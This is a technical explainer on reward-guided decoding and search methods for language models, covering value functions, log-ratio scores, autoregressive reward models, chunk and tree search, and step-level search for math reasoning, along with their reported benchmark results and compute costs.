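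Xie and colleagues set out a stricter ideal called score consistency. If one complete response has a higher reward than another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They argue that picking the highest-scoring token at every step would then lead to the best response. But few realistic rewards allow useful scores that meet this condition. If the best response begins with A, the second best with B and the third best with A, then A and B must have equal scores, so the score can't guide the choice between them.

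They also warn that enforcing score consistency may damage a reward model's judgment of what the text says. Their training method therefore discards a pair of prefixes if an ordinary reward model prefers the one from the worse response. It also gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference. Adding this method to existing search methods raised GPT-4's ratings of the output by 3.6% to 10.3%.

### Completing the text first

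Lookahead avoids the problem of scoring prefixes. For each candidate, the base model finishes the text and the reward model scores the result. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over many completions gives an estimate that converges to $V$ as the number of completions grows.

The estimate is noisy when it is based on few completions. In the example with correct and incorrect responses, drawing one completion from each prefix correctly favours B 64% of the time and wrongly favours A 4% of the time. The other 32% of the time, the two rewards are equal and neither prefix is favoured. The problem is worse if a few rare completions account for most of the average. In the example where 1% of A's completions earn a reward of 10, $V(A)$ is about 221 with $\beta = 1$. A sample of ten completions has about a 90% chance of including none of these, which gives an estimate of 1. If it includes exactly one, the estimate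 is about 2,200.

Lookahead also takes a lot of computation. Completing ten candidates for every token of a 128-token response means generating about 81,000 extra tokens. Transfer-Q, a lookahead method from 2024, reduces this by generating only 20 tokens ahead, but the reward model then has to score unfinished texts again. In tests by Xu and colleagues on one graphics processor, Transfer-Q still took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS.

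### Training a value function

A value function moves the cost of lookahead into training. The developer samples many responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and trains a network to predict the final score from every prefix. The usual loss is the squared error,

$$\sum_{t} \big( V_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_t) - \text{target}(y) \big)^2,$$

where the target is the same for all prefixes of a response. The same prefix, or a similar one, appears in the data with different endings and therefore different targets. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, so the network learns an average over completions without ever seeing one computed.

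If the target is $e^{r/\beta}$, the network learns $V$. Several methods, including the one in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), instead use the reward $r$ itself as the target and take the exponential afterwards. The two procedures aren't equivalent. In the first example, taking the exponential afterwards gives B a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.53, a small difference. In the second example, with $\beta = 1$, it reverses the ranking, because A's average reward is only 0.1.

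Another way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. It adjusts the prediction for each prefix towards the network's own prediction one token later, and uses the true reward only at the end of the text. During training, information about the reward spreads backwards from the end to earlier prefixes.

A value function depends on the base model that produced its training completions. An opening that usually ends badly with a weak model may end well with a stronger one. Rashid and colleagues point out that controlled decoding, a 2024 method based on such completions, needs new samples and retraining for every base model.

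A better-founded target doesn't guarantee better results either. In one set of tests, controlled decoding had an average reward of 0.32 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, although the researchers were testing their own competing method.

### Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one

The fourth score needs no separate value function if a tuned version of the model already exists. Suppose that training has turned the base model into the tilted distribution $\pi^*$. The next-token rule can then be read backwards, as a way to find $V$ from the two models' probabilities:

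$$\log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{p(v \mid s)} = \log V(s \circ v) - \log V(s).$$

The left side is the log-ratio for one token, and the right side is the gain in $\log V$ from adding it. Summing over all the tokens of a prefix cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(s)}{p(s)} = \log V(s) - \log V(\text{prompt}).$$

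The last term is the same for every candidate, so ranking prefixes by their log-ratio gives the same order as ranking them by $V$. In the first example, the log-ratio for B is log(0.535/0.3), or 0.58. This equals log 6.11 − log 3.43, where 3.43 is the value of the prompt.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a token-level version of this result for models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses by treating $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a complete response as its reward. The training labels apply to whole responses, yet the log-ratio seems to locate faults within them. When the researchers inserted a false salary and a false job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, the log-ratio changed mainly at the tokens with the errors. They show this for a few examples and call for larger studies.

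Real training reaches the tilted distribution only approximately, so the log-ratio is the value function for a somewhat different reward. Its advantage over a separately trained network is that its scores for prefixes and complete responses are always consistent. For any tuned model $\pi$, averaging $\pi(y)/p(y)$ over the untuned model's completions of a prefix $s$ gives exactly $\pi(s)/p(s)$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this consistency keeps a value function's errors from compounding over the length of the text, as they can in a separately trained network.

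*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to steer a much larger model. The large model needs no tuning, but the equality with $V$ holds only for the small one. The score measures how well a text would turn out if the small model completed it, judged by the reward implied by that model's tilted distribution. The large model may complete the same prefix quite differently.

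Liu and colleagues compared log-ratios with trained value functions by using 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 to steer larger versions in writing positive film reviews and summarising posts. Trained value functions were much better for ranking pieces several tokens long, but log-ratios were better for adjusting next-token probabilities, most clearly on the reviews. One token usually changes the expected reward very little, so a small error in a trained value function may hide the change. Errors in log-ratios may add up over a longer piece.

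### Autoregressive reward models

Xu and colleagues answer the criticism of prefix scoring by changing the form of the reward model. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward for a response is its log-probability under that model:

$$r(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training uses ordinary preferences between complete responses, but the score is now a sum of scores for individual tokens. Since the probabilities of all completions of a prefix must add up to the probability of the prefix, the scores of complete responses determine the scores of prefixes. They can no longer be arbitrary in the way that Rashid and colleagues describe. The next-token rule is

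$$q(v \mid s) \propto p(v \mid s)\; \pi_r(v \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

One evaluation of $\pi_r$ scores every token in the vocabulary.

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities doesn't exclude any set of preferences. Preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. For any reward function, some constant makes the values of $e^{r}$ sum to one. Xu and colleagues conclude that their model can represent any tilted distribution that an ordinary reward model can.

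However, this result concerns complete responses and doesn't guarantee that the next-token rule samples from the tilted distribution. In the first example, if each first token has one correct and one incorrect completion, an ideal autoregressive reward model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, because their completions earn the same two rewards. The rule then leaves B's probability at 0.3 instead of raising it to 0.53. Steering at the later tokens still raises the share of correct responses to 74%, compared with 82% under the tilted distribution. Unlike a log-ratio, which divides by the untuned model's probabilities, the token scores don't depend on how likely the base model is to write each completion. Token masking distorts the distribution for the same reason.

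The approximation worked well. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter base model. The autoregressive reward model's answers won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. Against Transfer-Q, they won 66% and lost 28%. The result against a model trained with DPO was nearly even, at 48% to 45%. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, slightly less than with ARGS.

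Because training doesn't involve the base model, the same reward model can steer different base models, provided they share a vocabulary. A user can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, by raising each model's token probabilities to a chosen exponent and multiplying the results. Adjusting the exponents changes the balance without retraining anything. *UniARM* (2026) describes a successor called PARM, which builds the trade-off between objectives into the parameters of one reward model, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies autoregressive reward models to systems that answer questions about images.

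## How do reward-guided searches work, and how much do they improve the output?

Reward-guided search uses scores for prefixes to decide which candidates to keep. The main design choice is how much text the base model writes before the scorer compares candidates. This can be a single token, a few dozen tokens or, in best-of-$N$, the whole response. Longer pieces need fewer comparisons, but the base model uses more computation on text that the search will drop.

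### Steering by attribute

Before reward models were common, researchers steered text towards single attributes, such as a formal style or a positive tone. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute, and multiplies each token's probability by that prediction. Suppose the next word could be "gonna", with probability 0.3, or "going", with probability 0.2. If the classifier puts the chance of a formal text at 10% after "gonna" and 80% after "going", the products are 0.03 and 0.16, so "going" becomes more likely. BEAMR, from 2022, used an attribute classifier to reweight the candidates in a beam search. FUDGE's training method also works for rewards, and Liu and colleagues used it to train the value functions that they compared with log-ratios.

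### Adjusting every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, put a reward model in the classifier's place. At each step, the base model proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, usually 10. The program combines each token's log-probability with the reward model's score for the extended prefix:

$$s(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w \, r(\text{prefix} \circ v).$$

It then adds the token with the highest score. For example, suppose a user asks for advice on job interviews and $w$ is 1.5. If "What" has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 0.4, its score is 0.1. If "Have" has a log-probability of −1.6 and a reward of 1.4, its score is 0.5, so the search picks "Have". In the paper's example on this topic, greedy decoding produced a question about what kind of work the user wanted, which the user had already said. The ARGS output began "Have you tried preparing for the interview?"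 and went on to practical advice.

The main test of ARGS used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. This percentage is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing any preference. The reward model that guided the search also measured the result, so some increase is unsurprising.

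GPT-4 gave a more independent judgment on 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding, 55.33% with top-p sampling and 54.33% with top-k sampling. Top-k sampling won the other 45.67%, so ARGS lost to it more often than it won if more than about 9% of the comparisons were ties. Greedy decoding is repetitive, which may explain much of ARGS's advantage over it.

### Selecting chunks

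Comparing candidates after every token takes thousands of calls to the reward model, so several methods compare longer pieces of text or look further ahead. DeAL, a 2024 method, keeps a beam of prefixes and scores them using lookahead. Controlled decoding, which uses the trained value function mentioned earlier, can work in blocks. The base model samples several continuations of a fixed length, and the search appends the one with the highest value before sampling again, keeping only one prefix between rounds.

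Weak-to-strong search uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to guide a larger model, and it keeps several prefixes at a time. Zhou and colleagues call the procedure chunk-level beam search. Its three settings are the beam width $W$, the number of continuations per prefix $K$, and the chunk length $L$.

1. The search starts with $W$ copies of the prompt.
2. For each kept prefix, the base model samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens, which gives $W \times K$ candidates.
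3. The two small models compute the log-ratio of each candidate from its first token to its last.
4. The search keeps the $W$ candidates with the highest log-ratios and returns to step 2. Finished responses stay in the set and compete with the others.
5. When all the kept candidates are finished, the search returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

Suppose $W$ and $K$ are both 2, and the kept prefixes A and B have log-ratios of 1.2 and 0.9. The two continuations of A add 0.1 and −0.4, and those of B add 0.8 and 0.2. The four candidates score 1.3, 0.8, 1.7 and 1.1, so the search keeps one continuation of B, at 1.7, and one of A, at 1.3. A search that kept only one prefix would have dropped B in the previous round.

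Best-of-$N$ is the special case with one prefix, $N$ continuations and chunks long enough to hold a whole response. The procedure becomes ordinary beam search, with the log-ratio as its score, when chunks are one token long and every token in the vocabulary is used as a continuation.

Sampling the continuations matters because the log-ratio doesn't measure how probable a text is under the large model. If a strange token has a probability of 0.0001 but a very high log-ratio, an exhaustive search will find it, while 16 samples will include it as the next token only about 0.16% of the time. Sampling therefore keeps the output close to the base model without an explicit KL penalty. It also lets the program use only text from the large model, not its probabilities. If the small models have a different vocabulary, the program converts each candidate to text and splits it into their tokens.

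### What the search costs

A chunk search that keeps four prefixes and samples four 30-token continuations of each takes ten rounds to produce a 300-token response. Each round generates 16 × 30 = 480 tokens, for a total of 4,800, the same as best-of-16 (16 × 300). But the chunk search scores 16 candidates in every round, so it calls the scorer 160 times, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

| Procedure, for a 300-token response | Tokens generated | Calls to the scorer | Rounds of comparison |
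|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates per token | 300 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Best-of-16 | 4,800 | 16 | 1 |
| Chunk search, 4 × 4, 30-token chunks | 4,800 | 160 | 10 |
| Chunk search, 4 × 4, 5-token chunks | 4,800 | 960 | 60 |

The compute needed for each scorer call depends on caching. If the scorer caches its intermediate results, it processes only the 30 new tokens in each call, and the total is 4,800 tokens, the same as for best-of-16. If it starts from the beginning of the response each time, it processes 26,400 response tokens in total, and the prompt 160 times. As in ordinary beam search, a new round also can't start until every candidate has finished the previous one.

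Steering a model through a commercial service adds computation. When Zhou and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct through OpenAI's API, the service kept no cache between requests, so it had to process the whole text again for every new chunk. They lengthened the chunks to 100 tokens to limit the repeated processing.

### How much chunk search gains over best-of-N

Zhou and colleagues first used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to steer larger models in writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. Instead of human judges, they used a separate reward model both to label the preferences on which they tuned the small model and to score the outputs. Using the same reward model for both favours every method guided by the small models, but the comparison between those methods is still fair.

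On summaries, chunk search clearly beat best-of-16 and nearly matched larger models that the researchers had tuned directly. On film reviews, adjusting individual token probabilities with a well-chosen strength worked better than chunk search, probably because tone often depends on single words. With 16 candidates in total, reviews did best with one prefix and 16 continuations, and summaries with eight prefixes and two continuations each.

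A harder test used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the benchmark corrected the win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. Two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, served as guides. Best-of-$N$ used the same log-ratio score and the same number of candidates, 16 for the two smallest models in the table and 4 for the others.

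| Steered model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Chunk search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Chunk search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

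Chunk search raised the win rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points with Zephyr and 3.5 with Tulu. Best-of-$N$ alone gave about two thirds of that gain with Zephyr but only a third with Tulu, so the benefit of choosing during generation depends heavily on the guide. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Several of the gaps between chunk search and best-of-$N$ are smaller than that, but chunk search had the higher win rate in all ten comparisons, and two separate reward models also ranked it higher in all ten.

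The tuned Tulu model had a win rate of only 9.5% by itself, yet using it as a guide improved a model that scored 34.4%. This is possible because the large model writes every candidate and the small pair only ranks them. A model may be able to pick out a better answer without being able to write one. Another possible explanation is that the guides favour the same kinds of answers as the judge. Developers had tuned both guides on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had rated, and the judge was a later version of GPT-4. The test doesn't show whether people would have seen the same improvement.

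### Using two scorers in one search

After comparing log-ratios with trained value functions, Liu and colleagues built Integrated Value Guidance, which uses each score where it worked best. The log-ratio adjusts the probability of every token while the base model samples a chunk. The value function then ranks the completed chunks, and the search keeps the best.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Liu and colleagues used two prefixes, two continuations per prefix and 30-token chunks. The table gives their results with the Tulu pair and a value function they trained separately. Best-of-4 used the same value function, and GPT-4 Turbo was again both opponent and judge.

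| Steered model | Alone | Best-of-4 | Chunk search, log-ratio | Chunk search, value function | Both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9% | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6% | 28.7% | 28.6% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

Scoring with the trained value function instead of the log-ratio improved chunk search for every model, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Combining the two scores helped less consistently. Across these tests and a second set with different guides, the combination did worse than chunk search with the value function alone in three of eight cases. It was also noticeably slower, because the two models behind the log-ratio have to process every token as the base model writes it. The researchers conclude that chunk search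 alone may be more efficient in practice.

The opposite pairing can make answers much worse. When the value function adjusted individual tokens, a separate reward model's average score for Mistral's answers fell from −5.72 to −11.12. The best method in the table raised the score from −5.72 to only −5.05.

### Searching a tuned model for its most probable text

Ordinary beam search can also become a reward-guided search if the model has already learned from preferences. If its training has reached the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, the probability of a prefix $s$ is $p(s)V(s)/Z$, as the previous section showed. Taking logarithms gives

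$$\log \pi^*(s) = \log p(s) + \log V(s) - \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for all candidates, so a beam search that ranks prefixes by the tuned model's log-probability ranks them by the base model's log-probability plus $\log V$, which equals $r/\beta$ for a complete response. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument to equate likelihood search on a DPO-trained model with a search that uses a separate reward model and value function.

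They tested it with Pythia 2.8B, which they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 posts with the human-preferred summaries in the dataset. Increasing the beam width from 1 to 5 raised the win rate by 10 to 15% and required changing only one line of code. With wider beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

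Rafailov and colleagues take the growing length as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. The repetitive loops described earlier could also contribute. The win rates and lengths alone can't separate the two explanations. A wide beam usually makes translations too short, so preference training appears to have shifted the error from too short to too long.

The gain at width 5 also did not carry over to more capable chat models. Zhou and colleagues ran plain beam search on the four Llama chat models from their AlpacaEval test. With a width of 16, the win rate rose from 10.1% to 10.2% for Llama 2 7B and fell from 22.9% to 21.9% for Llama 3 8B. With a width of 4, it fell slightly for Llama 2 70B and rose slightly for Llama 3 70B. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rewards implicit in these models don't match GPT-4 Turbo's preferences well. The match was much closer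 for the Pythia model, which had learned one narrow task from comparisons between summaries and was then judged on summaries.

### Tree search with the value model from training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, trains a value model alongside the language model, but developers usually discard the value model afterwards. Separately from Integrated Value Guidance, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search used in the Go program AlphaGo. Unlike beam search, which extends all its kept prefixes in step, this search spends more effort on promising branches and can return to branches it passed over earlier.

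To choose one token, the program runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. **Select.** The program starts from the current prefix and moves down the tree until it reaches a prefix it hasn't examined.
2. **Expand.** The language model proposes the most probable next tokens, and the program adds them to the tree as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model predicts the final reward from this prefix. If the text is finished, the program uses the actual reward.
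4. **Back up.** The program updates the average values and visit counts of all the prefixes on the path.

In the selection stage, the program follows the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$Q(v) + c \; p(v \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(v)},$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average value found so far after $v$, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much to explore. For example, the current prefix has 16 visits and $c$ is 1. A token with probability 0.6, average value 0.2 and 10 visits scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/11, or 0.42. One with probability 0.1, average value 0.5 and 2 visits scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 4/3, or 0.63, so the program explores it next. After the last simulation, it chooses a token according to the visit counts and starts again for the next position.

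The method, called PPO-MCTS, changes one detail of the standard algorithm. It starts each unexplored token with the value of the prefix it extends, instead of zero. PPO's values can be in the tens, so if unexplored tokens started at zero, the first token with a high positive value would look far better than any of them, and the search would behave like greedy decoding.

The largest gains came when the task was to continue a prompt with the opposite sentiment. With 50 simulations per token, the share of continuations with the wanted sentiment rose from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive targets and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative ones. For positive targets, human raters found the tree search's text closer to the wanted sentiment in 49% of comparisons and the PPO model's text closer in 27%. But the improvement in sentiment came with some loss of relevance, as raters more often found the PPO model's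 text to be on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive targets and 50% to 30% for negative ones.

Best-of-50 made almost no difference in this test, with success rates of 51.5% and 65.6%. The researchers used the value model to choose among the finished texts, and the result mostly reflects that scorer rather than best-of-$N$ itself. When about half of a model's continuations are positive, a set of 50 will usually contain many positive ones, and an accurate scorer would nearly always pick one. Choosing by the actual reward would have been a stronger baseline, so the result doesn't show that tree search beats best-of-$N$ in general.

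The PPO chatbot trained on HH-RLHF was already good at its task, and tree search raised its average reward only from 1.718 to 1.753. By the usual preference formula, people would prefer a response with a reward 0.035 higher about 51% of the time. Human raters gave the tree search a win rate 5 points higher than the PPO model alone. Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered the average reward to 1.700, slightly below the result without any search. Choosing each token by its value, without building a tree to look ahead, lowered it to 0.895.

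Each simulation evaluates both networks, so by a simple estimate, 50 simulations per token make generation 100 times slower, though the program can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

### Training on what the search produces

A value function learns from responses that the base model wrote, but a search deliberately moves towards responses that the base model rarely writes. Its predictions are therefore least reliable where the search relies on them most. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with iterative value refinement:

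1. The developer trains a value function in the usual way, using four responses from the base model for each training prompt.
2. The value function steers the base model as it writes a new set of responses.
3. The value function trains again, this time on the steered responses.

The reported experiments used two rounds of training. The second round changes the data and redefines a prefix's value as the average reward when the steered model, rather than the base model, completes it. This definition better suits a search that will continue steering, but it ties the value function to a particular strength of steering.

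The search is a chunk-level beam search that samples $B$ continuations from each of $B$ prefixes and keeps the best $B$ of the $B^2$ candidates. The researchers mainly measured reward, using the kind of reward model that supplied the training targets, and they used GPT-4 as a check against inflated scores. In multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 rated the steered response better than the base model's in 77.52% of comparisons. However, an unsteered model is an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain best-of-$N$ would have achieved with the same computation.

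### Spending more of the budget at the start

Most searches consider the same number of candidates throughout a response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* proposes considering more at the beginning, because the rest of the response often depends on how it opens. For example, when a user asks for help with hacking, the first sentence of the response usually determines whether the model refuses.

AdaSearch, the simpler of its two methods, keeps one prefix and samples a decreasing number of continuations. For a response of four blocks, it might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each time. Both schedules generate 12 blocks. AdaBeam applies the idea to a beam by changing its width. If the search keeps $k_i$ prefixes after block $i$ and samples $k_i$ continuations for each of the $k_{i-1}$ prefixes before it, the total number of blocks is

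$$\sum_i k_{i-1} k_i, \qquad k_0 = 1.$$

A constant width of 3 takes 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 blocks, while widths of 6, 3, 2 and 1 take 6 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 32. The two schedules therefore need slight adjustment to use the same amount of compute, even though both sets of widths add up to 12.

The experiments compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 at an equal budget on eight models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 judged the output. On HH-RLHF prompts, AdaSearch beat the unsteered model more often than best-of-30 did for all eight models, by an average of 6.5 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSearch won 78.0% of comparisons and best-of-30 won 68.7%. For positive film reviews, the average advantage was 5.2 points. A reward model with 0.3 billion parameters guided the search on HH-RLHF, so the model guiding the search was quite different from the one judging the output.

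These figures combine the effects of two changes, selection after every block and an uneven budget. A comparison with a constant number of samples per block is a better test of the uneven budget. The decreasing schedule did best on all four datasets in the study, followed by the constant schedule and then an increasing one. The tasks may favour drawing more samples early, since harmlessness and tone both show in the first sentence. The researchers note that a story's plot twist or the last line of a program may need more of the budget.

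### Search compared with preference training

Instead of steering a model at every request, developers can train it once on preferences. Khanov and colleagues compared the two approaches using OPT-1.3B, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies. Higher numbers are better in every column of the table. Diversity measures how rarely phrases repeat, and coherence measures how closely the response relates to the prompt.

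| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

The reward model in the first column guided ARGS and trained the PPO model, but DPO never used it. GPT-4 also rated ARGS as at least as good as PPO in 72.33% of comparisons. The trained models may have been weak baselines, though, because a diversity of 0.096 indicates very repetitive text, which a well-trained model shouldn't produce. The tests by Xu and colleagues in the previous section suggest a different ranking for a 7-billion-parameter model, because their method clearly beat ARGS but was only about even with DPO.

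Search can also improve a model that has already had preference training. The chat models in the AlpacaEval tests had such training, as did the PPO models that the tree search improved. In the AdaSearch experiments, steered output from a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B beat the same model's unsteered output on 73.2% of HH-RLHF prompts. Liu and colleagues found that even after four times as many training steps, their PPO models produced the wanted sentiment less often than the tree search did, and the text from the model trained for positive sentiment became much less fluent.

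A model trained on the reward generates responses faster than a reward-guided search does. For a 300-token response, the trained model generates 300 tokens, while a chunk search with 16 candidates generates 4,800. The difference in speed is smaller for lighter search methods. ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding in one test with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and a chunk search with four candidates added little waiting time for Llama 2 70B because the candidates ran in parallel.

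The objective is easier to change with search than with PPO. An operator can use a different reward model for each request, or adjust the reward's weight, whereas a PPO model must be retrained whenever the reward changes. This advantage is smaller for search methods that use a trained value function, because they need a new one for each reward and often for each base model.

The approaches also require different access to the model. Preference training changes the model's parameters, so it requires either access to them or a provider that offers training as a service. ARGS and Integrated Value Guidance need next-token probabilities, and Integrated Value Guidance's log-ratio adjustment also needs models with the same vocabulary. PPO-MCTS needs a value model that developers rarely release. Chunk search only needs the model to continue a given text, so researchers outside OpenAI could use it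 to steer GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

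## Does searching over reasoning steps beat drawing many independent answers?

An early mistake can ruin the solution to a mathematics problem. A search could drop the solution at the mistake and use the computation to extend partial solutions that are still correct, if it can identify them.

### Extending solutions one step at a time

Step-level beam search resembles the chunk search described earlier, except that candidates grow by a whole reasoning step, often a line of text. The scorer is usually a process reward model, which reads a problem and an unfinished solution and scores each step. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the base model samples $N$ first steps. In each round, the search keeps the $N/M$ candidates with the highest scores and samples $M$ next steps for each, until the solutions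 are finished or 40 rounds have passed. As with chunk search, the base model writes about as much text as it would for $N$ independent solutions. Snell and colleagues count the two as equal compute, but they don't include the compute used by the scorer.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests two kinds of step score. Its process reward model predicts whether a step is correct. Its outcome value model is a value function, which estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from the current prefix. A true but useless algebraic identity should score well with the process reward model and badly with the value model. Researchers don't always use the names this way. Snell and colleagues' process reward model is also a value function, because they trained it on estimates of how often completions sampled from each step succeeded.

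Search and independent sampling both produce several finished solutions, from which majority voting or best-of-$N$ can choose the answer. Weighted best-of-$N$ combines these two selection methods by adding up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If one solution gives 12 with a score of 0.9 and two give 15 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, best-of-$N$ returns 12 and the weighted version returns 15. Snell and colleagues used the weighted version for both search and sampling.

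### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose each step is right 80% of the time and one wrong step ruins a solution. A search with 16 candidates per round will almost always have a correct step among them, so it fails mainly when the scorer discards every correct prefix. Suppose this happens in 5% of rounds. The table gives each method's chance of finding at least one correct solution.

| Steps in the solution | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | Search |
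|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 84% | over 99% | 60% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 17% | 95% | 36% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 13% |

For 20-step solutions, search does better than drawing 16 independent samples but much worse than drawing 256. Drawing more samples keeps raising the chance of getting a correct solution, while the scorer's mistakes limit search no matter how many candidates it considers. Search compares better on longer solutions, because the chance that a sample gets every step right falls faster than the chance that search keeps a correct partial solution at every selection.

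Real scorers don't have a fixed error rate, and keeping more prefixes should reduce the damage from their mistakes. The table also measures only coverage (another name for pass@k) and leaves out the choice of a final answer.

### Gains at small budgets

Snell and colleagues tested search with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They prompted the model with a few worked examples, and it had no training in long reasoning. They allowed up to 256 solutions per problem.

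At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-$N$. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it was often less accurate than best-of-$N$. Lookahead of up to three steps generally did worse than the other methods after accounting for the extra generation it required.

The overall result hides large differences between problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. In the next two, it consistently beat best-of-$N$. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

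One explanation is that the scorer's guidance helps more on harder problems, where the base model rarely produces correct solutions. On easy problems, the model already produces many correct solutions, and a stronger search mostly amplifies the scorer's errors.

Some of the outputs support this explanation. Searches sometimes returned solutions of only one or two steps, or ended with repetitive steps that added nothing. For one simple equation, the search reached the correct answer of 1,600 and then restated it for several more lines, including "That's our answer." The process reward model scored these lines between 0.91 and 0.95, so the scores gave no signal to stop. The answer was still right in this case, but the model was clearly rewarding something other than progress.

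Choosing the best search setting for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-$N$ with a quarter of the budget, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. However, this comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, 128 times the budget of 16. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

### When the scorer drops every good prefix

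Yu and colleagues directly measured how often the scorer is at fault. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on ordinary step-by-step solutions and tested them on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in coverage from independent sampling to search for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

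| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

These comparisons give both methods the same number of finished solutions, but the search used more compute. It sampled eight continuations for every prefix it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text. That makes its lead with one finished solution less impressive and its losses with 32 worse.

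To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the value model and kept eight prefixes. They completed each candidate several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated valid candidates at some step and then dropped all of them. In the other failures, the base model produced no valid candidate at some step.

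With up to 256 candidate first steps, more problems had at least one valid step, but the scorers' success at keeping a valid one barely improved, levelled off or fell. Widening the search may therefore stop helping beyond some point. The losses were also greater on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out Level 5 problems, the value model's loss on them at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

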